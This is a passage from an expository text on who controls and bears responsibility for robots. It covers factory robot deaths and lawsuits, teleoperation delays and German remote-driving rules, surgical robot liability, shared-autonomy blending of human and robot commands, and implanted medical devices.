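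Zone 140 therefore still had power, and its wall to zone 130 stayed down. She apparently moved the stalled robot clear. The sensors in zone 140 then seem to have registered a full fixture as empty, which could happen if a part shifted by four millimetres. A robot from zone 130 came in with another hitch and crushed her head. Her pendant controlled the robot from zone 150 but not the one from zone 130.

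Within hours, someone had reprogrammed the line so that opening any door would shut all of it down. It could have been programmed that way from the start. Stopping one zone at a time allowed more production during repairs, but a worker who crossed between zones might be standing among live robots.

Her husband sued six companies. Law360 reports that one robot maker left the case in 2019 because none of its machines were involved. The table shows what happened to the main parties.

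| Party | What it controlled | Treatment in law |
|---|---|---|
| FANUC, robot maker | The arms and their basic controls | Left the case by agreement in June 2021 |
| Prodomax, integrator | The layout, the walls and the program that coordinated the line | Lost its attempt to have the product liability claims dismissed |
| Flex-N-Gate, buyer | The purchase and the choice of integrator | Dismissed in September 2021, as neither manufacturer nor seller |
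| Ventra Ionia, employer | Training, entry procedures and lockout | Paid $125,000 in workers' compensation |

In an earlier opinion, Jarbou (2020) mentioned Ventra's payment and noted that Michigan law makes workers' compensation the exclusive remedy against an employer. Ventra had at one point stopped paying and argued that Holbrook was acting outside the scope of her job.

In the 2021 opinion, Jarbou had to decide whether the line's program was a product. Holbrook's husband said it was not, partly because Prodomax had written it after installing the line. He wanted to sue for ordinary negligence, without the limit on damages that applied to product claims. Jarbou ruled against him, reasoning that the program determined how the line functioned and so was part of the product's design, wherever it was written. This seems right for a robot under programmed control, because Prodomax had decided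 in the program which robots would keep moving when a door opened.

Prodomax argued that it was not liable because Holbrook had misused the line. Under Michigan law that defence fails if the misuse was reasonably foreseeable, and Prodomax's own engineering manager had testified that the walls were meant to stop people from crossing between zones even when lowered. The lowered wall stood only 37 inches (94 centimetres) above a platform beside it. Jarbou rejected the defence, but allowed that the line might have been as safe as anyone could reasonably expect and did not find Prodomax liable.

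Deliberate entry was already a known problem. The Centers for Disease Control (CDC, 1985) reported on a death at another factory and judged that the barrier there was probably less effective at stopping people who entered on purpose than people who wandered in. The workers also seemed not to have recognised that the back of the robot could trap someone against a fixed pole.

The companies also fought over who should pay Flex-N-Gate's legal bills. Flex-N-Gate's standard terms included the kind of express promise that Litton had lacked, here made by the integrator to the buyer. Jarbou left a jury to decide whether Prodomax's price quotation was a formal offer, which would determine whether those terms applied. Such contracts can move the cost of an accident from one company to another without changing who controlled the machine.

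### The suit against Tesla and FANUC

In a more recent case, robotics technician Peter Hinterdobler sued Tesla and FANUC for $51 million in September 2025, Manufacturing Dive reported. He alleges that in July 2023, at Tesla's factory in Fremont, California, he was helping an engineer take apart a FANUC arm that was not being used for production. The arm allegedly hit him with the force of a counterbalance weight of about 8,000 pounds (3.6 tonnes) and knocked him unconscious. Plant Services' *Tesla targeted by $51 million lawsuit* (2025) describes the claims as negligent design and deployment. The claims were untested when that report appeared in October 2025, two weeks after the suit was filed.

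If his account is accurate, the task program may have had little to do with the injury, because a counterbalance can store enough energy to move an arm whose motors are off. The main questions would then be what the maker's instructions said about securing the arm, whether Tesla's procedure followed them, and who was directing the work. Because Hinterdobler was a Tesla employee, his claim against Tesla may also be barred by California's workers' compensation rules, which generally prohibit such suits but allow some exceptions.

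### What cameras and learned motion change

An arm with machine vision can find a part that lies ten centimetres out of place and plan its own path to it. The programmer decides which objects the arm should look for, where it may search and how fast it may move, but can no longer list every path in advance. For learned motion, engineers train a model on demonstrations or repeated trials, often in simulation, to turn camera images into movements. Nobody writes the rule behind a particular reach, although people choose the training examples, the tests and the conditions under which the arm may run.

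Learned motion makes safeguarding harder to plan. The integrator can watch the whole cycle of a fixed program and put the fence where the arm never goes, but when the motion is learned, it is safer to assume the arm may go anywhere it can reach. Engineers can set limits in a separate safety controller, which caps the arm's speed and region of movement and stops it regardless of the model's commands. The person who sets those limits may have more control over whether anyone gets hurt than the person who trained the model.

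Workers also lose some of their ability to anticipate the arm. Someone who works beside a conventional arm can get to know its path within a few shifts, but an arm that has learned its motions may move differently from one part to the next. Layne repeats a suggestion that designers should make robots' motions predictable to the people around them.

Better sensing could prevent some accidents. On the line where Holbrook died, the sensors checked only whether a fixture held a part. A camera might have detected her, but it could have saved her only if someone had also programmed the robots to stop when it detected a person.

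## Teleoperated robots: a person steers from a distance

A teleoperator, unlike the programmer of a factory arm, decides each movement as the robot makes it. In *Teleoperation and Beyond for Assistive Humanoid Robots*, Goodrich, Crandall and Barakova quote a classic definition by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, in which teleoperation most commonly means "direct and continuous control" of a robot. But the operator usually sees and feels the scene through equipment that other people designed, which can weaken control in ways that are hard to notice from outside.

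### From the hand to the robot and back

The distance between the operator and the work can be very short. Avgousti, Christoforou and colleagues (2016), in *Medical telerobotic systems*, explain that engineers often call a system telerobotic if any barrier separates the two. In one of the earliest uses, people handled radioactive material from behind leaded glass, and in keyhole surgery the barrier is the patient's body.

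An operator can steer a simple machine with a joystick, but someone steering a humanoid may wear a motion-capture suit or an exoskeleton, according to *Teleoperation of Humanoid Robots* (Darvish, Penco and colleagues, 2023). Software converts the person's movement into one the robot can make, since its arms may be longer or bend differently. The command then travels by cable or radio to the robot, whose controller works out what each motor must do. Cameras and other sensors send back the result, and the operator corrects the next movement.

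Some systems send the operator force as well as pictures. Darvish and colleagues call this bilateral teleoperation: the robot and the operator are directly coupled, so resistance at the robot's end pushes back against the operator's hand. This helps with delicate work but makes delay more troublesome. Suppose the robot touches a wall. The operator feels nothing at first and keeps pushing, then feels a large force and pulls back, but by the time the pull reaches the robot, the force has changed again. Robot and operator can end up swinging back and forth, and Goodrich and colleagues warn that even small delays can cause this.

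MELODY, a robot for remote ultrasound examinations, keeps its control loop on the patient's side. The specialist moves a dummy probe, the robot copies the motion, and a local controller limits the force on the patient's skin to 20 newtons, about the weight of two litres of water. If the link breaks, the robot stays where it is. The specialist steers the robot, but engineers set its force limit and its response to a broken link in advance.

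### How much the operator can still decide

*Tele-Traversability* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review of teleoperated ground robots, describes several modes of operation. In direct teleoperation, the operator sends speed and steering commands, and the robot carries them out unaltered. Software may mark hazards on the screen, but the operator can ignore them. The operator therefore makes almost every decision, and the robot will follow a command that takes it over a ledge the camera does not show.

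In safeguarded teleoperation, the robot checks each command against its own sensor readings and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. A shared-control system might guess where the operator wants to go or propose another route, but a safeguarded robot does neither. The operator still chooses the route but may be unable to override a blocked command, because the designers decide whether anyone can.

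A safeguard can protect bystanders from a tired operator, but it can also be wrong. Robots that judge terrain only by its shape sometimes mistake a bush for a solid obstacle. The operator would recognise the bush even from a late and partial picture, whereas the robot may misread fresh measurements. If a bush behind the robot triggers a safeguard that stops it from backing away from a fire, the operator has lost control of a critical decision. Anyone assigning responsibility then needs to establish who set the safeguard and why it had no override.

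Supervised operation is supervisory control from a distance. The robot drives itself, while the person chooses the goal and can step in. Feng and colleagues count this as the highest level of teleoperation, although it hardly fits Sheridan's definition of teleoperation because the person's control is neither direct nor continuous.

### What delay does to control

The distance a robot covers before a command takes effect is its speed multiplied by the delay. A vehicle moving at 30 km/h travels 8.3 metres per second, so it covers 2.1 metres during a delay of 250 milliseconds. The delay is the time the picture takes to reach the operator's screen plus the time the command takes to reach the brakes or steering.

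The operator's reaction time adds to the delay. If a driver needs one second to react and the vehicle slows by 5 metres per second every second, stopping from 30 km/h takes about 15 metres with the driver on board and about 17 metres with a remote driver. The difference is modest for a single emergency stop. The delay probably affects steering more, because the driver corrects constantly and each correction responds to a position that the vehicle has already left.

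Germany's regulation on remote driving, published in the Bundesgesetzblatt as *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025), sets a limit of 0.2 seconds for the two parts together. If the delay goes above that, the console must warn the driver and show a lower speed, which the driver then has to reach safely:

new speed = current speed × 0.2 / measured delay

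At 50 km/h and a delay of 0.25 seconds, the new speed is 40 km/h. If the delay persists, the calculation starts again from 40, so the vehicle keeps slowing. The rule stops a worsening link from lengthening the distance a vehicle travels before a command takes effect, but that distance still depends on speed. At 80 km/h, the highest speed the regulation allows, a vehicle within the delay limit can travel 4.4 metres.

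A varying delay is harder to deal with than a steady one, which an operator can learn to allow for. Avgousti and colleagues note that engineers assumed a constant delay when they designed several of their methods for coping with it. Newer mobile networks have in theory cut their share of the delay to about 10 milliseconds, but the camera, video compression and screen add to the total.

As delays grow, continuous steering stops working, and operators shift from controlling the robot directly towards supervising it. A radio signal takes about 2.6 seconds to reach the Moon and return, so the operator of a lunar rover tends to make a short move, wait for the picture and then make the next. This is slow, and safe only if nothing else in the scene is moving. Signals to Mars take minutes, so operators send a Mars rover goals or sequences of instructions, and the rover controls its own wheels.

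### Surgery at a console

The da Vinci, made by the American company Intuitive Surgical, is the best-known teleoperated robot in medicine. The surgeon sits at a console, usually in the same room as the patient, and moves two hand controls while watching a magnified three-dimensional picture. In the version Avgousti and colleagues describe, three arms hold instruments and a fourth holds the camera.

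A computer between the surgeon's hands and the instruments can scale motion down, so that at a ratio of three to one, moving the hand three centimetres moves the tip one centimetre. It also filters out tremor, the small, fast shaking of the hand. The surgeon still decides where to cut, but the instrument does not copy the hand exactly, so after an injury an investigator would want the machine's record as well as the surgeon's account.

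Researchers have also worked on surgical robots that move with a beating heart, so that the heart appears still to the surgeon operating on it. The robot would then control more of the movement itself. If it misjudged the heartbeat, the surgeon could steer correctly and still cut in the wrong place.

Surgical robots differ in how directly the surgeon controls them. *A Timeline of Clinical Applications of Robots in Cranial Neurosurgery* (Khanom, Ward and colleagues, 2026) reviews twenty systems that surgeons have used on patients. It classes the da Vinci as "tele-surgical" because the surgeon controls it in real time. Many of the others follow a plan the surgeon made before the operation, under the surgeon's supervision.

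The best-known count of problems in robotic surgery is now old. Homa Alemzadeh and colleagues examined reports made to the US Food and Drug Administration between 2000 and 2013 and found 10,624, including 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 device malfunctions, such as burnt or broken pieces of instruments falling into patients. The figures show that instruments do fail, but they are a poor guide to blame, because the robot did not necessarily cause a reported death and hospitals do not report everything. They also do not compare robotic surgery with ordinary surgery. An assessment that Avgousti and colleagues summarise found less blood loss and shorter hospital stays with the robot, and no increase in severe complications.

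Long-distance surgery is rare, but it dates back to at least 2001, when a surgeon in New York operated on the gall bladder of a patient in Strasbourg using the Zeus robot. The team reported an average delay of about 155 milliseconds, which would meet Germany's limit for cars. But the connection ran over a dedicated optical fibre across the Atlantic, which Avgousti and colleagues consider unrealistic for ordinary use. In 2008 another team reported operating on ten patients over 1,300 kilometres with the CAS-BH5 robot. Khanom and colleagues found no data on its delay and no further clinical cases, so it is hard to tell how much margin those surgeons had.

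Distance matters most when an operation goes wrong. A surgeon at a console in the same room can walk to the table and open the patient up, whereas one in another city needs a colleague at the bedside who can take over. In a 2005 demonstration on pigs, control passed from one modified da Vinci console to another over the public internet. Such a handover could let a more experienced surgeon rescue an operation from afar, provided both surgeons always know which of them is in control.

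### Training and warnings: *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical*

In September 2008 Scott Bildsten, a surgeon in Washington State, used a da Vinci surgical robot to remove Fred Taylor's prostate. According to the state Supreme Court's opinion in *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc* (Owens, 2017), Bildsten had performed between 80 and 100 such operations by open surgery but only two with the robot, both supervised by an experienced surgeon. Taylor's operation was the first he performed with the robot unsupervised.

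Intuitive recommended simple cases for a surgeon's first unsupervised operations. It also advised against operating on patients with a body mass index of 30 or more or previous lower abdominal surgery. Taylor's index was 39, and he had had three such operations. Intuitive's warnings required tilting the patient steeply head-down, but Bildsten did not do this because of Taylor's weight. Taylor's rectal wall tore during the operation, and the surgeons had to switch to open surgery. Afterwards he was incontinent and could not walk without help. He died about four years later, and a doctor testified that the complications had hastened his death.

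Bildsten was at the controls and knew that Taylor "was not an optimal candidate". An expert witness for Intuitive told the jury that Bildsten had been negligent. But Harrison Medical Center, which owned the robot, had cleared him to operate alone after two supervised operations. Two other hospitals in the state required three and four, still far fewer than the 150 to 250 operations after which, experts testified, surgeons become confident.

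Taylor and, after his death, his widow settled with the surgeon, his partner, their practice and the hospital, leaving Intuitive as the only defendant at trial. The jury found that the company had not been negligent in warning Bildsten. The Supreme Court set the verdict aside because the trial judge had not told the jury that Intuitive also had a duty to warn the hospital.

Intuitive had relied on the learned intermediary doctrine, under which the maker of a medical product can meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor. Owens reasoned that a doctor stands between the maker and the patient but not between the maker and the hospital. A hospital needs its own warnings to decide which surgeons may use the machine. The court also held that the warnings should be judged under strict liability, not negligence.

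The court ordered a new trial and did not find Intuitive liable. It allowed the next jury to consider whether Bildsten's own negligence relieved the company of liability. It did not decide whether a manufacturer must train surgeons, because Taylor's side had dropped that argument.

Miller (2017), in *Washington Supreme Court Extends Medical-Device Manufacturers’ Duty to Warn*, called the decision an unwarranted expansion of the duty to warn. The law firm Morrison Foerster thought it an outlier that courts in other states were unlikely to follow, so it may be a weak guide to the law elsewhere. It is more persuasive as a description of control, because the hospital decided who could sit at the console and needed to know the risks to decide well.

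If an instrument breaks, investigators look at how the maker designed it and how the hospital maintained it. If the link fails, they ask who chose the network and who decided what the robot does without one. The safe fallback depends on the machine, since MELODY can hold its last position, but a car that held its last command would keep driving.

### Germany's rules for remote drivers

The German regulation took effect on 1 December 2025 and expires at the end of November 2030. The law firm CMS, in *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren*, describes it as a framework for trials on public roads. It covers vehicles that a person steers from outside and does not change the separate rules on automated driving.

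It requires remote drivers to be at least 21, to have held the right licence for three years and to work for the vehicle's keeper, normally the company that runs it. Their training must cover the causes of delay and how to compensate for it. They must sit at a fixed console in Germany, take a breath test for alcohol before each shift and drive only one vehicle at a time. The vehicle must bring itself to a safe stop if it loses the connection, if the driver leaves the seat, or if the driver stops paying attention and ignores the warnings.

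The keeper needs one permit for the vehicle and another for the area where it will run. It must also check the vehicle every day, test its drivers' competence regularly and store data from the journeys. The maker of the remote-driving equipment must supply a safety plan and maintenance instructions. Passengers get an emergency stop button, but the regulation generally forbids controls that let them steer.

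Legally, the remote driver is the vehicle's driver for as long as they are steering it or are supposed to be, so someone who wanders off mid-journey is still the driver. Under the older Road Traffic Act, the keeper is generally strictly liable for injuries the vehicle causes, while the driver is liable unless they can show that they were not at fault. The keeper's insurance must also cover the remote driver.

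An injured pedestrian can therefore claim from the keeper without first working out whether the driver, the network or the console failed. The companies can dispute that afterwards. The Bundesgesetzblatt text also requires the keeper to give its stored data to people who need it for a claim, which should make the dispute easier to settle.

### Whether a person at the controls settles responsibility

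Goodrich and colleagues mention the view that in fields such as elder care and military robotics, a human teleoperator brings a moral accountability that respects human life. This view has some merit, because an operator can refuse an order, notice that a situation has changed and explain their intentions afterwards. When a robot hurts someone, it also helps to know who was controlling it.

But the same action by a remote operator can deserve very different amounts of blame. Suppose a remote driver is travelling at 50 km/h when the delay jumps to 0.6 seconds. The vehicle now covers more than eight metres before a command takes effect, and it hits a cyclist. If the console gave a clear warning and the driver had time to slow down but did not, much of the blame is the driver's. If a software fault left the display showing a delay of 0.2 seconds, the driver may have done everything a careful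 person would do. And if the company had known for weeks that the signal failed on that street and kept sending vehicles down it, a manager who could not see the road made the most important decision.

In all three versions the driver was steering and helped cause the collision, but they had both the knowledge and the time to prevent it only in the first. Naming the operator is a good first step in an inquiry, but the inquiry should also examine the responsibility of the people who chose the link, wrote the warnings or decided that two supervised operations were enough.

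People can hold an operator to account only if they know there is one. In Germany, remotely driven vehicles must carry a notice on the side window that identifies them as remotely driven and gives an emergency telephone number. Someone who encounters a robotaxi supported by remote staff, or a household humanoid steered by a distant worker, may see no sign that a person is involved.

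## Shared autonomy: when human and robot commands are combined

A teleoperated robot carries out the operator's command, or may block it if the robot has a safeguard. A shared-autonomy system alters the command by adding its own movement, based on what its software infers the user wants.

People accept shared autonomy because some robots are very hard to steer without help. An assistive arm can typically move its hand in three directions and turn it in three more, but a simple joystick controls only two of these six movements at a time, so the user has to press a button to switch between pairs. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, cite interviews showing that people who had such arms generally did not try to eat with them because it took too much effort.

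### Input, policy and arbitration

In *Shared Control/Autonomy*, a review of 195 papers from 2020 to 2024, Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues write that a designer typically has to specify the user's input, the robot's own control and the rule that combines them.

The input most often comes from a joystick, keyboard or similar device (54 papers) or from a haptic device, which can push back against the hand (44). Some systems read muscle or brain signals, which are usually too coarse to complete the task without help.

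The robot's policy is the rule that turns the current situation into the robot's own next command. It may be a simple instruction to head for the nearest cup, or a model trained on human demonstrations.

The arbitration rule determines what the arm does with the two commands. It can add them, average them, replace one with the other, or remove part of the user's command.

### Blending two commands

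The simplest way to average the commands is linear blending:

u = (1 − α) × u_human + α × u_robot

Here u is the velocity the arm receives, and α is the robot's share, between 0 and 1. At α = 0 the user has full control, and at α = 1 the user's command has no effect.

Suppose two cups stand on a table, A to the left and B to the right. The user steers towards A at 10 centimetres per second. The software infers that the user wants B and steers towards B at the same speed, and its command has a weight of α = 0.7. If movement towards A is positive, the combined velocity is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (−10) = −4 centimetres per second. The arm therefore moves towards B at 4 centimetres per second while the user pushes the joystick towards A.

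The user may not be able to override the robot by pushing the joystick harder. To stop this arm, they would have to command more than 23 centimetres per second, which may be beyond the joystick's range.

Many systems tie α to the software's confidence in its guess. Javdani and colleagues tested a blending method, based on earlier work by Dragan and Srinivasa, that measures confidence by distance:

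confidence = max(0, 1 − d / D)

Here d is the distance to the nearest target and D is the distance beyond which confidence is zero. If D is 30 centimetres and the hand is 9 centimetres from cup B, confidence is 0.7. If α equals confidence, the conflict above would arise whenever a user had to pass close to B on the way to A.

Blending can also turn two good commands into a bad one. If a vase stands straight ahead, the user may steer left around it while the robot steers right. If the two commands have equal weight, their sideways parts cancel and the arm moves forward into the vase. This can happen because nothing in the method checks the combined movement before the arm makes it. Javdani and colleagues list this as one of blending's two main drawbacks. The other is that the robot gives no help until it is fairly sure of the goal.

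### Helping before the goal is clear

The software infers the user's goal by comparing their commands with what someone would do if they wanted each object. In Javdani and colleagues' model, the probability of a command falls exponentially with the effort it would waste. Suppose a push on the joystick is ideal for reaching cup A but would waste two units of effort if the user wanted cup B. Someone who wants A is then e², or about 7.4, times as likely to make that push as someone who wants B. If the cups were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the user wants A rises to 88%.

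The calculation should use only the user's commands, not the arm's actual movement. Otherwise, if the robot moved towards B by mistake, that movement would count as evidence that the user wanted B, and the calculation would give the wrong goal a higher probability.

Javdani and colleagues' alternative to blending can help the user before one goal stands out. For each movement the robot could make, it estimates the remaining cost of reaching each goal, multiplies each cost by that goal's probability and adds up the results. The robot then makes the movement with the lowest total. If both cups are ahead and equally likely, moving forward brings the hand closer to both, whereas moving sideways helps with one and hinders the other. The robot therefore moves forward, and turns only as the user's commands make one cup more likely.

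Engineers call this kind of problem, where the robot must act without knowing a relevant fact, a partially observable Markov decision process. An exact solution would take too long to compute, so the method assumes the goal will become known at the next step. Javdani and colleagues call this hindsight optimization. It is fast enough to update the arm 50 times a second, and it never moves the arm merely to see how the user reacts.

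The method assumes that people do not change their goal and that they steer as if the robot were not helping. The second assumption is doubtful, since some users in the experiments changed how they steered once they noticed the help.

### Virtual fixtures

A virtual fixture is a boundary or guide that exists only in software. It can keep a tool on a path, much as a ruler guides a pencil, or confine it to a safe region. Suppose a surgeon's command would move an instrument along a boundary at 4 centimetres per second and into it at 3. The fixture removes the motion into the boundary, so the instrument slides along it at 4 centimetres per second.

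Virtual fixtures don't depend on guessing the operator's goal, which makes them more predictable than blending. Surgical researchers use them often, and Hagenow and colleagues mention one system that guides the surgeon's needle during suturing. The surgeon chooses every movement inside the permitted region, but whoever drew the boundary controls where the tool cannot go. If the tissue has shifted since the scan used to draw that boundary, the fixture may let the instrument into an artery or keep the surgeon from reaching a bleeding one.

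### Better performance, less felt control

Javdani and colleagues compared their planning method with blending in two experiments. In the first, ten people with experience in robotics used joysticks to make an arm grasp a canteen, a block and a cup. They were faster with the planning method and moved the joysticks less, but felt more in control with blending. They also tended to prefer blending, but the difference was not statistically significant. One said of the planning method, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own". Some who preferred blending had often steered against the planning method's help.

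For the second, harder experiment, the researchers recruited 23 able-bodied people, 22 of whom used an assistive arm to line up a fork above one of three bites of food. Each had five attempts with direct steering, blending, the planning method and full autonomy, in which the robot chose the bite. The planning method was faster than direct steering or blending and led to more successful attempts. Participants felt less in control with each increase in help, from direct steering through blending and planning to full autonomy.

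Even so, people ranked the planning method above blending this time. The blending system had helped during only 31% of the task, and it took 29 seconds on average before its confidence was high enough to start. By then the user had usually done the hardest part, turning the fork to point down. Losing some control seems to bother people less when they get useful help in return.

The planning method had a fault that matters for responsibility. If the camera located the food incorrectly, the robot kept moving the fork back to the wrong place while the user tried to correct it.

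A more recent study linked help to a stronger sense of control. In *Affective Shared Autonomy*, Liang, Tian and colleagues (2026) had 30 people steer two robot arms to move blocks and test tubes. Ten had no help, ten had help that depended on the geometry of the task, and ten had help when software judged from their face, heartbeat and arm movements that they had been frustrated, stressed, tired or sad for a full second. On a scale from 0 to 10, the groups' average ratings of overall control were 5.8, 6.5 and 7.4 respectively.

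This does not refute the earlier result. The groups were small, and each person tried only one arrangement, so nobody could compare steering with and without help. The help also took over one arm completely for a short time and left the other to the user, whereas Javdani and colleagues' planning method acted on the same arm throughout. The software's estimate of a user's emotional state matched the user's own description only 26% of the time, so the third group's higher rating may have had little to do with reading emotions.

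Studies in this field usually have few participants. In the review by Hagenow and colleagues, the median was ten participants among studies with more than two, and most experiments took less than an hour. These experiments provide little evidence of how people feel after using such an arm for a year.

### Drilling into a wall in three modes

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-in-the-Loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics*, compared three control modes for a two-armed robot that installed brackets on a laboratory copy of a building façade. In the teleoperated mode, people controlled all of the robot's movements with a virtual-reality headset and hand controllers. In the semi-automatic mode, they chose the target and brought the tool near it, and the robot did the precise alignment and the drilling. In the automatic mode, the robot followed a fixed program with no operator.

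Ten novices each attempted every task ten times in each of the two modes that needed a person, and the automatic mode ran each task 100 times. The researchers then repeated the drilling under worse conditions, without the teleoperated mode. The table shows how often each mode succeeded.

| Task | Teleoperated | Semi-automatic | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drilling a hole | 53% | 82% | 96% |
| Placing a bracket | 4% | 81% | 97% |
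| Fastening a screw | 3% | 68% | 93% |
| Drilling in dim light | Not tested | 80% | 75% |
| Drilling with 75% of the target area hidden | Not tested | 73% | 33% |
| Drilling with other objects moving nearby | Not tested | 74% | 42% |

The automatic mode was best when everything was in the position set in the program. Under most of the worse conditions, its success rate fell sharply. The semi-automatic mode's success rate fell only a little, because the operator could reinterpret the scene, correct the position or try again. Operators also found drilling less demanding with the robot's help, and their average workload score fell from 61.7 to 32.9 out of 100.

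The teleoperation figures reflect the participants' inexperience more than the limits of teleoperation. Participants had 20 minutes to get used to the headset and three practice attempts per task, and two of the tasks required an awkward reversal of the arm. The standard for success was also low, since any measurable hole counted. Successful semi-automatic holes were on average 23 millimetres from the mark.

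In a separate test, Chen and colleagues varied which steps the operator performed. When the operator handled fine alignment as well as target selection and approach, success fell from 88% to 72%, and the average hole went from 3 to 12 degrees off perpendicular. Which part of the work the operator did mattered more than how much, and these novices were much better at choosing where to drill than at holding the drill straight.

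### Levels for medical robots

Medicine has its own scale for this division of work. Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017), in *Medical robotics*, proposed six levels:

| Level | Name | What robot and doctor do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No autonomy | The robot follows the user's commands, including when it scales down their movements |
| 1 | Robot assistance | The user steers continuously and the robot guides or supports, for example with a virtual fixture |
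| 2 | Task autonomy | The doctor starts a specific task, such as a row of stitches, and the robot performs it under supervision |
| 3 | Conditional autonomy | The robot proposes ways to do the task, and the doctor selects or approves one |
| 4 | High autonomy | The robot makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision |
| 5 | Full autonomy | The robot performs a whole procedure without a doctor |

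The important change for control comes between levels 1 and 2, where the doctor stops steering continuously and starts giving separate orders.

Few robots in clinical use have passed that point. In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) found 49 surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration cleared from 2015 to 2023. They put about 42 (86%) at level 1 and about 3 (6%) at level 3, which leaves about 4 at level 2. Their scale resembles Yang's but starts at level 1, so their level 1 probably includes some robots that Yang and colleagues would put at level 0.

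In *SRT-H* (2025), a team led from Johns Hopkins University reported that a robot had completed the clipping and cutting steps of a gall bladder removal on all eight pig organs it was tested on, without human intervention. The robot had learned from recordings of people doing the same steps. The organs were not in living animals, so the robot did not have to deal with breathing or serious bleeding.

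*On Healthcare Robots* (Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch, 2021) recommends universal standards for autonomy levels in healthcare, partly to clarify who is responsible. Such standards would probably help most from level 2 upwards, where the doctor hands a task to the robot at a definite moment, and less at level 1, where surgeon and software can both contribute to the same movement.

### Whose movement was it?

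Suppose cup B holds hot tea, and the arm in the earlier example knocks it over and scalds the user. The user was steering away from the cup. The robot's policy was directing the arm towards it at 10 centimetres per second and might have slowed the arm in time to grasp it. The arm reached the cup at 4 centimetres per second, a speed that neither the user nor the policy had commanded.

Responsibility for a movement is harder to divide under shared autonomy than when a robot follows a factory program or a teleoperator's command. This is because the movement results from the human's command, the robot's command and the rule for combining them, and each of the three could have been reasonable on its own.

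A 70% weight on the robot's command does not put 70% of the blame on the robot's side, because α measures only how much each command counted, not who knew of the danger or could have avoided it. For example, a user who deliberately steers at someone is to blame even if the software supplied most of the speed, and a user who steers carefully away from a hot drink is not 30% to blame if the robot spills it.

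Users may also fail to notice that the software is correcting them, which makes it difficult to blame them for not resisting the correction. Liang and colleagues' system displayed a message when help began, but participants concentrated so hard on the camera picture that they overlooked it. Some then found themselves working against the robot.

The amount of steering a user did is also a poor guide. Some participants in Javdani and colleagues' grasping study learned to let the robot do most of the task and made only small corrections. A record of their commands could make them look inattentive, although they were using the robot's help sensibly.

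An investigator also cannot rely on the user's account. After failures in the feeding experiment, people tended to blame the system even when they had been steering directly. They did not tend to blame it when using the two shared methods, even when the software had caused the error by lining up the fork in the wrong place. Having some control seems to have made them more forgiving of the software's mistakes.

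### Designs that make the answer easier to find

Designers can make assistance visible, though a message at the edge of a screen is evidently not enough for someone watching a moving tool. Hagenow and colleagues describe systems that signal the level of autonomy through the hand control, display the planned movement in augmented reality or change the robot's motion to show how it has interpreted the user's commands. If the user in the cup example had seen a marker on cup B a second before the arm turned, they could have objected. They would bear more of the responsibility if they had ignored the marker.

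Objecting to a robot's action is useful only if the user can override it. In most stages of Chen and colleagues' system, the operator can squeeze a grip button to replace the blended command entirely with their own, without having to outweigh the robot's. Limits on speed, force and working area still apply, and an emergency stop takes priority over everything. During drilling, the emergency stop is the only override. An operator who sees the drill going in crooked can stop it but cannot straighten it, so the designers remain partly responsible for what happens at that stage.

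A human veto carries a risk in surgery, because the virtual fixture it overrides may be meant to stop a slip of the hand. Letting the surgeon cancel the fixture with a deliberate action, such as pressing a separate pedal, seems a fair compromise, because it distinguishes a decision from a slip.

The system should also record α whenever it changes, together with the user's command, the robot's command, the inferred goal and the resulting movement. An investigator could then calculate what the arm would have done with either command alone. The log must include a definition of α, because Chen and colleagues use the same letter for the human's share. Under their convention, a value of 0.7 in the cup example would have sent the arm towards A.

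For some systems, α is not available. Javdani and colleagues' planning method adds the robot's movement to the user's without a fixed share for either, so the record would need to contain both commands and the probability the software gave to each goal. If it stored only the arm's position, nobody could later tell whether the user had been steering towards the tea or away from it.

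## Implanted devices: control from inside the body

Someone with an implant can't put it down the way the user of an assistive arm can let go of the joystick, and many implants act without any command from the wearer.

Some implants act on the body according to their own measurements. For example, a defibrillator shocks the heart, and some brain stimulators adjust their own current. Brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) instead send signals from the brain to a machine outside the body. A few implants have moving parts, such as a heart pump with a spinning rotor. The table shows a typical division of control, though individual models differ.

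| Device | Wearer | Clinician | Maker | Algorithm at runtime | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defibrillator | Almost nothing | The heart rate and delay that trigger treatment | The detection method and the range of settings | Whether to give a shock now | A clinician; usually also anyone who holds a suitable magnet over it |
| Adaptive brain stimulator | Whether to pause the adaptation | Limits, thresholds and speed of change | The available modes and the filtering of false signals | The current, within the limits | The wearer or a clinician |
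| BCI with robotic arm | What to attempt, and when | In trials, the research team: calibration and place of use | The decoder and the arm's limits on speed and force | Which movement the brain signals stand for | Anyone beside the arm; the wearer, if there is a dependable stop command |
| Heart pump | Batteries and cables | The rotor's speed | The pump, its controller and its alarms | Little beyond holding the speed | Anyone who disconnects the power, perhaps fatally |

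The heart pump has moving parts but makes few decisions. An experimental implant from Boston Children's Hospital is closer to a robot in the ISO sense. *In vivo tissue regeneration with robotic implants* (Damian, Price and colleagues, 2018) describes attaching the implant to the esophagus of pigs, where it pulled on the tissue under computer control to make the tissue grow longer. The pigs stayed awake and ate normally. Whoever set the pulling force controlled the treatment, and the pigs could not change it.

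### Settings that decide when to shock

If the heart beats faster than a set rate for longer than a set time, an implanted defibrillator gives a shock, sometimes after trying a burst of fast pacing. The patient may be unconscious by then, so their only real decision was to accept the implant.

The clinician's settings can greatly affect the patient. Moss, Schuger and colleagues (2012), in *Reduction in Inappropriate Therapy and Mortality through ICD Programming*, randomly assigned 1,500 patients to three sets of settings. The conventional settings started treatment at 170 beats per minute after a 2.5-second delay. Raising the threshold to 200 beats per minute reduced the risk of a first unnecessary treatment by about 79% and the risk of death by about 55%. Someone who gets a needless shock has reason to ask who chose the settings, although a doctor who used the conventional ones before 2012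 was following normal practice.

### How a closed loop adjusts brain stimulation

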